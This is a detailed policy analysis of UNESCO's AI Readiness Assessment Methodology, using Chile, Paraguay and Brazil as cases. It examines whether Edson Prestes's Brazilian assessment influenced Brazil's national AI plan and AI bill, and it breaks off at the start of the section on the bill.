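# Brazil's UNESCO AI Readiness Assessment, the Brazilian AI Plan and the AI bill

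## What UNESCO's readiness assessment measures and how it works

Brazil's AI readiness assessment studied the country's capacity to govern artificial intelligence ethically. In 2023 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, invited a Brazilian research group led by Edson Prestes to carry it out, using a method the agency offers to any interested member state. Brazil's Congress was debating an AI bill at the time, and the government wrote a national AI plan soon afterwards. The assessment could have influenced either, but the dates alone do not show that it did.

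### The Recommendation and its two tools

The method grew out of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which the agency's 193 member states adopted in November 2021. The Recommendation sets out values and principles, followed by eleven areas of policy action, including data, gender, the environment and health. It also has a chapter on monitoring. It is not legally binding.

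The governments that agreed to UNESCO's Recommendation had very different laws, budgets and staff, and nobody expected them to be equally prepared to carry it out. Paragraph 49, which UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) reproduces, commits the agency to "develop a readiness assessment methodology to assist interested Member States" and calls readiness "a dynamic status". Participation is therefore voluntary, and a result describes a country at one moment. Both the Recommendation and its implementation tools are optional, though UNESCO presents the tools, together with the monitoring chapter, as what sets the Recommendation apart from other international instruments.

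UNESCO's secretariat wrote the first draft of the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM). More than 20 outside experts then worked through it in five subgroups, and UNESCO launched the methodology in Prague on 13 December 2022. UNESCO's Brasília office co-published a Portuguese edition, *Metodologia de Avaliação de Prontidão*, in 2023.

UNESCO launched a companion tool, the *Ethical Impact Assessment*, on the same day as the RAM. It examines a single AI system, while the RAM examines a whole country. It is mainly for officials who buy AI systems for government. They use it to check whether a system has enough procedural safeguards to comply with the Recommendation, and to identify the reasonably foreseeable benefits and harms of using it in its particular setting.

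### What the questionnaire covers

A team applying the RAM starts with five general questions, such as which ministries are responsible for AI governance and whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service. The rest of the questionnaire covers five dimensions, each with qualitative and quantitative questions.

| Dimension | Example of a qualitative question | Example of a quantitative indicator |
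|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Is there a law or policy on government purchases of AI? | Score on the Open Data Inventory |
| Social and cultural | Is there a policy on AI's environmental impact? | Gender gap in internet use |
| Scientific and educational | Is there a policy on training teachers to teach AI ethics? | AI patents per capita |
| Economic | Is there a strategy for AI's effect on the labour market? | Share of job vacancies that require AI skills |
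| Technical and infrastructural | Does the country take part in setting AI standards? | Data centres per capita |

A qualitative question usually begins with whether a law or policy exists. If it does, the team gives its name and a link; if not, the team reports whether one is being developed. The first follow-up question is nearly always whether anyone has assessed the measure's efficacy. The national AI strategy gets the closest inspection, with ten follow-ups, including whether it has an ethical component, a detailed implementation plan, a budget, a body in charge, and provisions for monitoring. These are sensible questions about any strategy, so the RAM's influence is hard to detect. A government that publishes a plan with a budget and a monitoring system will match the questionnaire even if its officials never read it.

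Most of the figures come from public sources such as the International Telecommunication Union, the World Bank and the OECD, so the team can look up many of them. Where an international dataset leaves a country out, UNESCO allows local data "even if not fully comparable". Teams may skip individual questions as long as they cover every category, and they may add details that UNESCO didn't request. The methodology has no weights or formula for adding up the answers, so it produces a description of the country rather than a score.

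### Who does the work

UNESCO's outline of the process is an example that its field offices can adapt to local conditions and budgets. The agency first seeks high-level political support, because the assessment will need access to ministries' records. It also sets up a National Stakeholder Team, ideally with people from UNESCO's regional office, the country's UNESCO commission, the ministry in charge of AI, other ministries, universities, civil society and business. UNESCO then trains the team at a launch event, where the members agree on a timetable. Halfway through, the team may hold a workshop on what is still missing, and it can go back to senior officials if some data have been hard to get. A wider group sees a draft report at a final workshop, where the team also discusses whether the country should adopt the Ethical Impact Assessment.

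UNESCO supplies the method, the training and support from headquarters, and it uses the findings to plan its later help to the country. The government supplies access and information. The methodology is unclear about who leads the assessment. In the main text, an independent consultant or research organisation leads, with the stakeholder team in support. In the annex, the stakeholder team is "to lead on the Readiness Assessment" and the local consultant is optional, so a government that wants some control over the assessment can cite the annex.

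The process ends with a country report that includes a roadmap, which UNESCO draws up in consultation with the government. The report goes to the main national stakeholders and is published on UNESCO's Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory (hereafter the UNESCO Observatory), the website that hosts its country profiles. UNESCO states that the aim is not to rank countries against each other. The roadmap is not legally binding, and the only follow-up in the outline is that member states may ask UNESCO for a new assessment later.

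### Chile, the first finished case

Chile was the first country to complete the RAM. UNESCO ran the assessment as part of a project with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy. The project also covered Brazil, Senegal and Morocco. A local firm, Foresight, facilitated the work and drafted the report. Chile's science ministry coordinated the regional workshops and helped gather the information.

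Chile held its consultation in June and July 2023 in six regions, each with its own theme, such as work in Antofagasta, democracy in Valparaíso and the environment in Magallanes. According to UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023), more than 200 people attended in person and more than 100 experts joined online. The organisers used backcasting, in which participants imagine good and bad versions of the country in a distant year, here 2050, and then work out what people would have to do today to reach the good one and avoid the bad one. Participants supplied hopes, worries and proposals rather than checking the questionnaire's answers, and the drafters used these as a second source for the recommendations.

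The questionnaire itself produced findings like these:

- High-speed fixed internet reached 69.5% in urban areas in 2022 and 10.1% in rural ones.
- Research and development spending was 0.34% of GDP in 2020, low for an OECD country. (UNESCO's foreword calls this public expenditure, but the indicator covers all R&D in the country, private included.)
- The concentration of AI talent was 0.93% among men and 0.43% among women.
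- Chile had no law on government purchases of AI, and no duty to tell citizens or consumers that an AI system was in use.
- The data protection law dated from 1999, and only four of sixty proposed amendments had passed since.

The answer to the question about efficacy was mostly that nobody had checked. One exception was a programme that gave laptops to schoolchildren. Chile's budget office had evaluated it in 2022 and found no evidence of better grades or attendance.

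Chile's assessment made twenty recommendations, ten of them priorities, and named a responsible institution and a timeframe for each. It recommended giving the pending data protection and cybersecurity bills maximum urgency in 2023 and 2024, and setting up regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test AI products under a regulator's supervision. Several recommendations concerned Chile's 2021 National AI Policy. Under these, the science ministry would write the principles of UNESCO's Recommendation into the policy's section on ethics and regulation, revise the action plan, and set up indicators to track progress.

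In May 2024 Chile's government presented an updated AI policy and an AI bill. UNESCO (2024) said both followed the report's recommendations. At the event, Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, praised Chile for turning its assessment into concrete actions (Marca Chile, 2024).

This is the strongest case for the RAM's influence, but even here cause and effect are hard to separate. The government had begun revising the policy before the report came out. A ministerial committee for the revision first met on 4 August 2023, and the report describes the update as under way and due by the end of that year. Foresight Consulting (2024) describes its role as collecting information for the RAM and generating insights for the same update. The assessment was therefore part of the revision from early on, and it probably affected the ethics section, since the stated purpose was to bring that section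 into line with the Recommendation. The RAM deserves much less credit for the data protection bill, which was already in its final stages in parliament when the report urged its passage.

### How far the method has spread

UNESCO's totals count the countries it works with, including those that have not finished an assessment. At the Chilean launch, UNESCO spoke of ongoing work with more than fifty countries. Indice Latam's *RAM Methodology* put the number of countries applying the tool in Latin America at 14, but that figure doesn't show how many had completed reports. For 2024, UNESCO reported helping 60 member states bring the Recommendation's principles into their laws and policies, though that help did not necessarily include a RAM.

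Reports are still being published, though, and many recent ones cover Asian countries. OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) records Cambodia's report, and UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) appeared in November 2025. UNESCO (2026) scheduled the launch of the Lao report for 27 January 2026. India's electronics and IT ministry launched its report jointly with UNESCO at the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In Latin America, El Salvador's report came out of work with its national AI agency, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*.

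In Paraguay, two government bodies asked UNESCO for the assessment in 2024, but a civil society organisation, TEDIC, led the research. The team consulted 88 stakeholders between August and November 2024 and made ten recommendations. The report was launched publicly on 28 November 2025, shortly after Congress approved a data protection law, one of the report's recommendations.

### The main objection, and UNESCO's reasons

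An obvious concern about the RAM is that the government being assessed helps produce the result. Its ministries sit on the stakeholder team and hold much of the information, and its officials have a say in the roadmap. UNESCO also needs the government's goodwill to carry out the assessment. In its report on Chile, UNESCO thanks the science ministry for its "indispensable" cooperation.

Chile's report, however, lists weak enforcement, insufficient penalties and an inadequate authority among the defects of the country's data protection law, and it states plainly where policies do not exist. If closeness to government softens the reports at all, it is more likely to soften the overall verdict than the facts. UNESCO's foreword to the Chilean report endorses a "fundamentally optimistic" vision in which ethical regulation and economic growth go together. TEDIC's account of the Paraguayan conclusions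 contains almost the same sentence, although Paraguay's institutions are quite different.

A second complaint is that the results are hard to compare, partly because they use local data. The Chilean report shows that even international data can mislead. It gives two counts of Chilean AI publications from 2012 to 2022, both built on the same open database. Chile's national AI centre counted 4,016 and the OECD counted 13,627, because they label AI papers differently. Comparing one country's local count with another's OECD count would therefore reflect these differences in labelling.

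*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes the RAM as a tool for national diagnosis and policy dialogue, with a different purpose from a score based on the text of a country's policies. Researchers who want to compare countries can use other instruments, such as the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose 2026 edition covers 135 countries and jurisdictions with 38 indicators.

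UNESCO deliberately chose not to rank countries. It reasons that countries start from different stages, that a tailored account of a country's gaps is more useful to a ministry than a ranking, and that the exercise should push governments to collect data they lack. The methodology still allows comparisons on specific topics so that countries can learn from each other.

*Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (Diallo, Smith and colleagues, 2024) offers some independent support for this reasoning. It examined the Government AI Readiness Index, a ranking by the consultancy Oxford Insights. For its open data indicator, the index relied on a source that covered only 23 African states, and countries without data received a zero. The paper also found that Mauritius, the top African country in the ranking, had weaknesses in its data regulation that its score did not capture. The paper does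 not discuss the RAM, but it calls for targeted qualitative assessments of single countries, which is close to what UNESCO offers.

The design does allow comparisons between a country and its own past. UNESCO intends countries to repeat the assessment and has committed to keeping the documents from each country's first one, so that a later team can measure progress against the roadmap. Anyone outside UNESCO needs the published report to make the same check.

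## Who carried out Brazil's assessment, and what it found

Edson Prestes, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul (UFRGS), led the group that carried out Brazil's assessment. By the end of July 2024 the group had held public hearings and made recommendations. Web and news searches on 6 December 2026 found no published report, so this section does not include the official findings. The group did publish an article about the absence of indigenous and other traditional communities from Brazilian AI policy.

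### The team

Most of what is known about the exercise comes from that article. UNESCO released it on 31 July 2024, with Prestes billed as "lead RAM expert for Brazil". Prestes, Barbosa and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Brazil’s Indigenous Populations*, give these affiliations:

- Edson Prestes and Renan Maffei: Institute of Informatics, UFRGS
- Lutiana Valadares Fernandes Barbosa: Federal Public Defender's Office
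- Viviane Ceolin Dallasta Del Grossi: Federal Public Defender's Office and the University of São Paulo's law school
- Gustavo Macedo: Institute of Advanced Studies, University of São Paulo
- Cynthia Picolo Gonzaga de Azevedo: Laboratory of Public Policy and Internet (LAPIN), a civil society research organisation

The six refer to "our group" without giving a full list of members, so other people may have worked on the assessment too.

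The World Economic Forum's profile *Edson Prestes e Silva Júnior* lists Prestes as a former member of UNESCO's Ad Hoc Expert Group, the outside experts who prepared the Recommendation's first draft. He also sat on the UN Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation and chaired a working group on ethics in robotics at the IEEE, an engineering body that writes technical standards. He therefore already knew the Recommendation well, but he was also measuring his country against a standard he had helped to write. His background also makes it harder to tell whether the RAM influenced Brazilian policy, because he could have spread the same ideas as an expert on the Recommendation even without the RAM.

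The Federal Public Defender's Office (Defensoria Pública da União) gives free legal help to people who cannot afford a lawyer and defends the rights of vulnerable groups. Its staff were working on AI before UNESCO's invitation. In a letter to the commission of jurists that advised the Senate on AI law, the office introduced a research group on migration and decisions made by AI, with Barbosa among its members.

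None of the six authors lists a ministry as an employer. This fits the version of UNESCO's method in which an independent research organisation leads, and it makes concerns about governments assessing themselves less pressing in Brazil. The Public Defender's Office had even criticised the federal government over a facial recognition requirement in 2022. But a team of outsiders has no obvious way to get its conclusions into a ministry's plans.

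### The hearings and the government's part

In the month that UNESCO published the RAM, ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy* already listed Brazil among the countries applying it, and named the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation among the funders.

The public account of the Brazilian consultations is very short. Prestes and colleagues write that the group held public hearings and, in announcing them, made "a great effort" to attract people usually left out of such debates, such as indigenous people and quilombolas, whose communities were founded by people who had escaped slavery. They don't give the dates, places or format of the hearings, or say how many people came and whether any indigenous or quilombola representatives were among them. The hearings must have taken place between the invitation in 2023 and the article's release on 31 July 2024,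 but no source found gives more precise dates.

No source found describes multistakeholder workshops in Brazil either. They are optional, but their absence would matter because a final workshop lets people object to the draft report, whereas a hearing lets them raise concerns before it is written. There is no public sign that anyone outside the Brazilian team had a chance to object to the draft.

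The government's role is just as unclear. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) would have been the natural counterpart because it was responsible for the national AI strategy, but none of the sources reviewed names it or any other ministry as a partner in the RAM. Government involvement is clearer in Chile, where the science ministry took part, and in Paraguay, where TEDIC credits the ministry for information and communication technologies and the national science council.

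The only clear evidence of the UNESCO Brasília office's involvement is the Portuguese edition of the methodology. UNESCO credits the edition's technical coordination to Marlova Jovchelovitch Noleto, the office's director, and Fábio Eon Soares, who coordinated the office's work in the human, social and natural sciences. The credits show that they oversaw the translation, but not whether they also oversaw the assessment.

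### No published report found

A report may exist, because the December 2026 searches were not exhaustive and did not cover the UNESCO Observatory's page on Brazil, where a report would normally appear. Until one is found, there are no official RAM results to cite for Brazil in any of the five dimensions, and no list of recommendations. Prestes and colleagues write that the team "provided recommendations", but they don't list them or name the recipient.

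Two other publications are easy to mistake for the missing report. One is the *Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence readiness and capacity assessment* (2024), which UNESCO produced with MCTI and Cetic.br, a Brazilian research centre on the information society. The toolkit is separate from the RAM.

The other is a ranking released on 25 November 2026 by two business schools, IMD and Fundação Dom Cabral. Grupo AMANHÃ's *Brasil é 54° país em ranking global de prontidão para IA* (2026) reports that the ranking put Brazil 54th of 70 economies, behind Chile and ahead of Argentina, with a score of 66.23. The RAM has no overall score, so any headline that gives Brazil a "readiness" number or rank refers to a different assessment.

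Brazil's report could have influenced policy without being public, since officials could have read a draft or heard the recommendations in a meeting. But outsiders can't compare it line by line with the plan or the bill, as they can in Chile. They have to rely on dates, citations, the people involved and the one substantial text the team is known to have released.

### The July 2024 article

The article argues that indigenous peoples and other traditional communities have a right to take part in making AI policy, and that Brazil has mostly ignored that right. It does not present these claims as results of the RAM.

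Their main example is the 2021 Brazilian AI Strategy (EBIA, from its Portuguese initials). The government prepared it drawing on specialist consultants, comparisons with other countries and a public consultation. Prestes and colleagues accept that the drafting team had a balance of men and women, but object that nobody considered racial and cultural diversity or the participation of traditional peoples. They also point out that the finished strategy does not mention indigenous peoples.

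Any reader can confirm the omission by checking the strategy, but the reason for it is harder to establish. The article treats it as the clear result of who drafted the strategy. That is plausible, but a drafting team with indigenous members might still have produced a general document that named no particular group. The public consultation also gave outsiders a formal way to contribute, though the article has no evidence on how many indigenous people knew about it or could have used it.

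This criticism closely matches two follow-up questions in UNESCO's RAM questionnaire, on whether a diverse team, "including men and women, minorities", created the national strategy and whether different stakeholders had a say. The article finds that the EBIA's team was diverse in gender but not in race or culture, and that a consultation took place but important people were missing from it. The passage may well have come out of the team's work on the questionnaire, though the article doesn't say so. Even if it did, it covers only a small part of the assessment. The article has nothing on Brazil's research spending, labour market or computing capacity.

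The authors make a similar complaint about Congress, which had been debating AI regulation since 2021. They count only one indigenous speaker at a public hearing in that time. Time'i Assurini, from the Xingu region in the state of Pará, addressed the Senate in October 2023, and the authors credit civil society organisations with getting him there.

Time'i had already spoken in April 2023 at *Invisible Voices and AI*, an event that the Public Defender's Office organised with the Brazil Conference at Harvard University. He described outsiders arriving with tractors to destroy forests and rivers, and asked of digital technology, "for what and for whom?" He wanted tools to help keep the forest standing, because his people were tired of only reporting its loss. The source describes this event separately from the RAM hearings, so his words should not be read as testimony to the assessment.

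Brazil had 1,693,535 indigenous people in 2022, under 1% of the population. The authors count 274 indigenous languages, none of them official. They connect this to a point Mohamad Najem made as a panellist at a 2023 forum on business and human rights. He said developers train generative AI mostly on Western languages, above all English, so it can miss the context of other regions. The authors also warn Brazil against simply importing foreign technology and regulation, which they think could create a new kind of colonial dependence. They criticise UNESCO's report on AI and indigenous peoples in Latin America and the Caribbean for mentioning Brazil only in a list of indigenous organisations.

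The legal case rests on two international texts. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which is not binding, calls on states to consult indigenous peoples in good faith, and to obtain their free, prior and informed consent, before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. The International Labour Organization's Convention 169, a binding treaty that Brazil has ratified, also requires consultation.

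It is debatable whether these duties apply to a document like the EBIA. Convention 169 covers measures that may directly affect the peoples concerned, while a national strategy of broad aims affects almost everyone indirectly. A government lawyer could argue that the duty begins later, when an agency plans a particular system. The likely objection is that this is too late, because bias that goes unchallenged early can be carried into later policies and services. That is a good reason to consult early, whether or not the convention requires it.

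The article calls for "effective participation" and for future laws to take account of traditional communities. It doesn't propose a clause for the AI bill or a consultation procedure for the government, so its influence is hard to trace. A later plan or bill that mentions indigenous peoples would be consistent with the team's argument, but indigenous organisations were demanding consultation long before the RAM existed.

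### Facial recognition and the fishers' register

The article's most concrete example is the federal register of fishers. Artisanal fishers must be registered to work legally, and registration also affects the benefit they can claim when fishing is closed to let stocks recover. The government required them to register again through an online system, SisRGP 4.0, which included a facial recognition check.

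Prestes and colleagues say the government violated Convention 169 by leaving fishers' organisations out of the discussion of the new system. They also write that the system "does not recognize the artisanal fishing population", especially its quilombola and indigenous members, and they call this institutional racism.

The second charge could mean two things. The software may have failed to match the faces of black and indigenous fishers to their photographs, or many fishers may never have reached that step because they lacked a suitable phone, a connection or a usable photograph on file. Dropping the requirement would help in both cases, but only a failure to match would be a fault in the AI. Identifying a matching problem would require error rates by ethnic group, while identifying an access problem would require the share of fishers who finished the process. The paper includes neither figure,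 nor the number of people the check kept off the register, so the example shows a plausible harm without establishing its size or cause.

The complaint about consultation is stronger here than for the EBIA, because a register that determines who can work directly affects fishing communities, and the people it covers were easy to identify in advance. The convention would still apply only to people who meet its definition of indigenous or tribal peoples, and not every artisanal fisher does.

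In November 2022 the Federal Public Defender's Office sent the government a technical note on the matter. Among other measures, it recommended removing the facial recognition requirement from applications for public services, so that traditional communities could exercise their rights. It also recommended that the government implement UNESCO's Recommendation. Unlike a court order, the office's recommendations are not binding, and the article does not report what the government did in response.

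The note came out a month before UNESCO launched the RAM and before the Brazilian team received its invitation, so it cannot be a finding of the assessment, even though two of the article's authors belong to the office that issued the note. It also shows that a Brazilian public institution was already using UNESCO's Recommendation to argue with the government. A later Brazilian document could therefore cite the Recommendation because of the note, or because its writers had read the Recommendation itself, even if the RAM played no part.

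## Whether the assessment shaped the Brazilian AI Plan

Brazil's government wrote its national AI plan (PBIA) between March and July 2024, after UNESCO invited Prestes's team to assess the country. No document found shows that the plan's writers used the assessment. The team's public views mainly concern the participation of indigenous and quilombola communities. The team criticised the EBIA for omitting this participation, and the plan omits it too.

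### From the EBIA to the plan

MCTI issued the EBIA on 6 April 2021. It had nine axes, and its first specific objective was to help draw up ethical principles for AI, according to Senado Federal's *Avaliação de Políticas Públicas* (2025), an evaluation Senator Marcos Pontes wrote for the Senate's science committee. The strategy's most tangible results included a network of applied research centres, which connect universities with companies in fields such as health and farming.

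In 2023 the government announced a revision to fix the strategy's deficiencies. The Centre for Strategic Studies and Management (CGEE), which supports MCTI with policy studies, took on the revision. It was still revising the EBIA when work on the new plan began, according to *O Ecossistema Brasileiro de Ciência, Tecnologia e Inovação em Inteligência Artificial* (Penna, 2025), a presentation to the Senate by one of the centre's directors.

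President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva asked the National Science and Technology Council for the plan on 7 March 2024. Ministers sit on the council with representatives of scientific societies, universities and industry. According to MCTI's *Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan* (2025), Lula wanted technology that would improve Brazilians' lives and follow ethical and non-discriminatory principles. On 7 June, MCTI set up a working group to draft the proposal. It led the group, which also included participants from several ministries, CGEE, the National Confederation of Industry and academia.

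The ministry describes the consultation as highly participatory. *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, a presentation by Valadares, an MCTI director, lists six workshops with 300 participants, 117 institutions represented, and more than 30 bilateral meetings. Council members also submitted 22 documents with 289 proposals. The workshops included civil society as well as companies, regulators and government IT bodies.

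The workshops were separate from the RAM. They collected proposals for a government plan, while Prestes's team held its own public hearings for UNESCO. None of the accounts of the plan's preparation mentions those hearings.

Luciana Santos, the science minister, presented a draft to the council on 23 July. Members had until noon on 25 July to send comments, according to the council's minutes (Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia, 2024). The council's proposal followed on 29 July. MCTI and CGEE published what the minister calls the final version in 2025, though they intend to keep updating its lists of actions.

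The July draft of the plan had 62 long-term actions, and the 2025 edition has 54. The axis on regulation lost two of its seven actions, and its name changed from "Regulation and Governance of AI" to the more modest "Support for the Regulatory and Governance Process of AI", which suits a plan written while Congress was debating the law. The minutes list a risk assessment method and regulatory sandboxes as highlights of that axis. Neither is a separate action in the 2025 edition, although the introduction to the axis still mentions risk assessment methods.

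### Five axes and R$23 billion

The plan covers 2024 to 2028. It has 54 long-term ("structuring") actions and 27 "immediate impact" projects, such as automatic transcription of telemedicine consultations.

| Part of the plan | Planned investment | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate impact projects | R$435.04 million | 1.9% |
| Axis 1: infrastructure and AI development | R$5.79 billion | 25.2% |
| Axis 2: public awareness, education and training | R$1.15 billion | 5.0% |
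| Axis 3: AI in public services | R$1.76 billion | 7.6% |
| Axis 4: AI for business innovation | R$13.79 billion | 59.9% |
| Axis 5: support for regulation and governance | R$103.25 million | 0.4% |
| Total | R$23.03 billion | 100% |

The total includes credit and matching investment from companies, so it isn't all government spending. Valadares gives a total of R$23.23 billion for 2025–29, and the extra R$200 million is all in Axis 3.

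Infrastructure and business innovation receive 85% of the plan's money. The subjects closest to UNESCO's Recommendation are mostly in Axis 5, which receives less than 0.5%. Guides and research networks cost much less than supercomputers, so the small budget doesn't prove that the government thought these subjects unimportant. But even a strong UNESCO influence on Axis 5 would not have changed most of the plan.

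The July draft proposed a new high-level council, an executive committee and thematic chambers to run the plan. Two members of the National Science and Technology Council preferred to use that existing council. The 2025 edition instead gives coordination to the Interministerial Committee for Digital Transformation, which advises the president and has no decision-making power.

### What would count as influence

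An explicit citation would be the clearest evidence that the assessment shaped the plan, though officials can cite a document without having used it. Shared people or institutions would show that ideas could have passed from the assessment to the plan, but not that they did. Matching content would be evidence only if no other source explained it better, which makes it the hardest kind to judge in AI policy, because so many governments and organisations recommend the same things. Dates can rule out influence but can't establish it.

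The assessment could have influenced the plan, since UNESCO's invitation came before Lula's request. The team's article appeared on 31 July 2024, two days after the council finished its proposal, so it came too late to affect the proposal. The team had made its recommendations by then, but it isn't known whether officials could have seen them before the proposal was finished. The article could still have affected the 2025 edition of the plan. MCTI was revising that edition well after July 2024, since the text refers to an OECD paper from October 2024 and a Chinese AI model launched in 2025.

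The 2025 edition of the plan does not mention UNESCO, its Recommendation or the RAM. The plan's list of abbreviations includes the OECD and the United Nations, and its references include three OECD works, one of them on how countries have carried out the OECD's AI principles. The plan uses the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom as examples of how to govern AI.

The council's minutes of 23 July don't mention UNESCO or the RAM either, but they only summarize one meeting, so the omission is weak evidence that the assessment had no influence. The plan's omission is stronger evidence. Chile's government and UNESCO both publicly linked Chile's updated policy to its assessment, and Brazil's ministry could easily have done the same in the plan, which has a bibliography. Officials could still have used UNESCO's advice without crediting it.

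### The people, and the G20 toolkit

None of the six people who wrote the team's article is on the plan's lists of council members, working group members and technical staff. The Federal Public Defender's Office, LAPIN and UFRGS are also missing from its list of participating institutions. These lists leave out the 300 workshop participants and the academics in the working group, so a member of the RAM team may have taken part without being listed.

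The plan's writers were, however, connected to the RAM itself. Seven MCTI officials on the plan's lists also worked on the *Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Capacity Assessment*, which Brazil produced for its G20 presidency. They include Henrique de Oliveira Miguel, the ministry's secretary for digital transformation, and Renata Mielli, a special adviser to the minister. The toolkit team used insights from an event in Brasília on 17 April 2024, less than six weeks after Lula asked for the plan. The officials were therefore very probably working with UNESCO's questions while they helped to write the plan.

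MCTI coordinated the toolkit, UNESCO's secretariat co-wrote it, and NIC.br, Cetic.br's parent organisation, supplied research and data analysis. The toolkit's title page is dated September 2024, but Cetic.br lists it under 9 December 2024.

The toolkit draws heavily on the RAM. Cetic.br and its partners explain that they built the questionnaire on UNESCO's and adapted its dimensions from the RAM's five, adding a sixth by treating national policies and strategies separately. Like the RAM, the toolkit combines written answers with international statistics and does not rank countries. It includes more data on how evenly technology and skilled people are distributed.

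It is still not Brazil's assessment. The report compares what the governments of 17 G20 members said about themselves, with data from seven guest countries. It found, for instance, that 15 of the 17 had a national AI strategy and the other two were developing one. Its three recommendations are for the G20 as a whole. None of the six known members of the Brazilian RAM team is among the toolkit's listed contributors.

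The toolkit therefore makes it harder to credit the assessment for anything in the plan that resembles UNESCO's ideas. Officials who already had the questionnaire and were writing with UNESCO staff could learn what UNESCO recommends without Prestes's team.

### Comparing the content

Without the team's recommendations, the best text to compare with the Plan is the team's July 2024 article, in which they demanded that traditional communities take part in making AI policy.

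The 2025 edition doesn't contain the words "indigenous" or "quilombola", though it makes related general commitments. It calls for AI to respect "cultural, regional, and peoples' diversity" and for work with affected communities, and it recommends the active participation of "diverse groups" in designing and governing AI systems. But it provides no seat, procedure or budget for traditional communities, and it doesn't mention Convention 169.

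The language project is a good test of the assessment's influence. The plan would fund large language models trained on Brazilian data and intended to reflect the country's diversity. The action specifies models in Portuguese and mentions no indigenous language. Prestes and colleagues had drawn attention to Brazil's indigenous languages, and if they had influenced the text, it might have mentioned at least one.

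The general wording on diversity has other possible sources. Lula had asked for non-discriminatory AI from the start. At the July meeting of the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia, Ambassador Laudemar Aguiar, of the foreign ministry, stressed the importance of ethnic, regional and gender diversity in the plan. The minutes of that meeting contain the only reference to indigenous and quilombola communities found in the records of the plan's preparation. An official said that Lula had shown enthusiasm for the plan the previous Friday, at a meeting with social movements that included these communities. The minutes don't record anyone asking the communities for their views, and by then the draft was nearly finished.

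Axis 5 looks more promising at first, because its five actions are about responsible AI and governance. Each has at least one other plausible origin:

- **Guides to responsible AI.** These would adapt "global standards" to Brazil, which could include UNESCO's Recommendation. But the plan doesn't name the standards, its references point to the OECD's principles, and the EBIA had already made ethical principles an objective.
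- **A national centre for algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI.** It would study the risks and safety of AI systems and make them easier to audit. The European Commission opened a European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in 2023. The plan doesn't cite it, but the name is very similar and the plan uses other EU bodies as examples.
- **OBIA, the Brazilian AI observatory.** The plan would consolidate it as Brazil's main source of information on AI. The G20 toolkit traces OBIA to the EBIA, so neither the RAM team nor the plan invented it.
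- **Two research networks**, one to support AI governance in Brazil and one to support its part in international debates. The first is meant to reduce dependence on foreign expertise. That fits the team's warning against importing foreign regulation, but national sovereignty is a theme of the whole plan, from its cloud storage to its supercomputers.

The Recommendation itself could have influenced several of these actions, because it was public from 2021 and the officials knew it through the toolkit. Senado Federal describes the EBIA as aligned with both OECD and UNESCO references, although elsewhere it stresses the OECD's guidelines. The EBIA came out seven months before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, so it could have drawn only on a draft or earlier UNESCO work, and not on the RAM, which came later still.

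The plan also has features that the RAM questionnaire covers for any national strategy, such as a budget and a coordinating body. The revision of the EBIA is a simpler explanation for these features than the assessment, though the assessment could have prompted them. Senado Federal confirms that the plan used material from the revision. Penna describes the plan as more concrete than the EBIA, with five axes instead of nine and explicit governance.

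The revision is also the most likely way the assessment could have influenced the plan without leaving an obvious trace. CGEE was re-examining the EBIA at about the same time as Prestes's team was assessing Brazil, and the RAM requires assessors to examine the national strategy closely. The team could have sent its criticisms to CGEE, which could then have passed some of them into the plan. No source found shows that this happened, but CGEE's working papers from 2023 and 2024 or the team's unpublished recommendations might.

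### Carrying out Axis 5

The Senate evaluation of December 2025 criticises how the government was managing its AI policy. It treats the EBIA and the plan as one policy and applies nine criteria, using official documents and public hearings from 2025. It found that the policy partly met eight criteria and insufficiently met the ninth, risk management. Pontes found no formal set of progress indicators, no baselines and no regular progress reports. It was also unclear which body would be accountable for the results.

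Pontes was science minister when the EBIA came out, so he was judging his own work as well as a later government's. But readers can check much of his criticism against the plan. The 2025 edition promises a measurable goal with a deadline for every long-term action, but its annex gives only a "challenge" and "expected impacts". Some goals exist elsewhere. Valadares lists numbers and deadlines for the training actions in Axis 2, such as 5,000 places on AI courses within three years, but lists none for Axis 5.

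This makes progress on Axis 5 difficult to measure. OBIA was already operating in 2024, so its existence is not an achievement of the plan. The evaluation doesn't cover the five actions individually. The projects listed as under way in Valadares's undated presentation are for research, training and industry. They include eight new AI research institutes, compared with a goal of four. It is unclear whether the government had issued the guides, opened the transparency centre or set up the two networks by late 2026.

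The evaluation also raises the RAM team's main concern. Senado Federal warns that without effective ways to hear traditional communities, people with disabilities, racial minorities and other groups, the policy will tend to reproduce inequalities. A senator was still describing much the same gap sixteen months after the team's article, but did not mention the assessment.

No source found shows that anyone monitors the plan with RAM indicators. In October 2025 CGEE was developing a dashboard and an internal reporting form, which Penna describes without mentioning the RAM. Pontes proposed a public panel of indicators broken down by region and population group, with the EU's AI Watch and Stanford University's AI Index as models. The ministry's target for public understanding of AI, 85% of the population within two years, relies on an Ipsos poll that the AI Index reports.

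OBIA could change this. One of its tasks is to develop indicators on AI in Brazil, and it is linked to NIC.br, which analysed the data for the G20 toolkit. Brazilian monitoring could therefore include some of UNESCO's questions, but they would come from the toolkit, not from the assessment that Prestes led.

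## Whether the assessment shaped the AI bill

The jurists who drafted Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023) finished before UNESCO invited Prestes's team to assess the country, so the assessment cannot be the source of the bill's basic design. It could have affected later versions, but no source found shows that it did. UNESCO's Recommendation is more likely to have shaped that design, because the agency's Brasília office sent it to the jurists while they were drafting.

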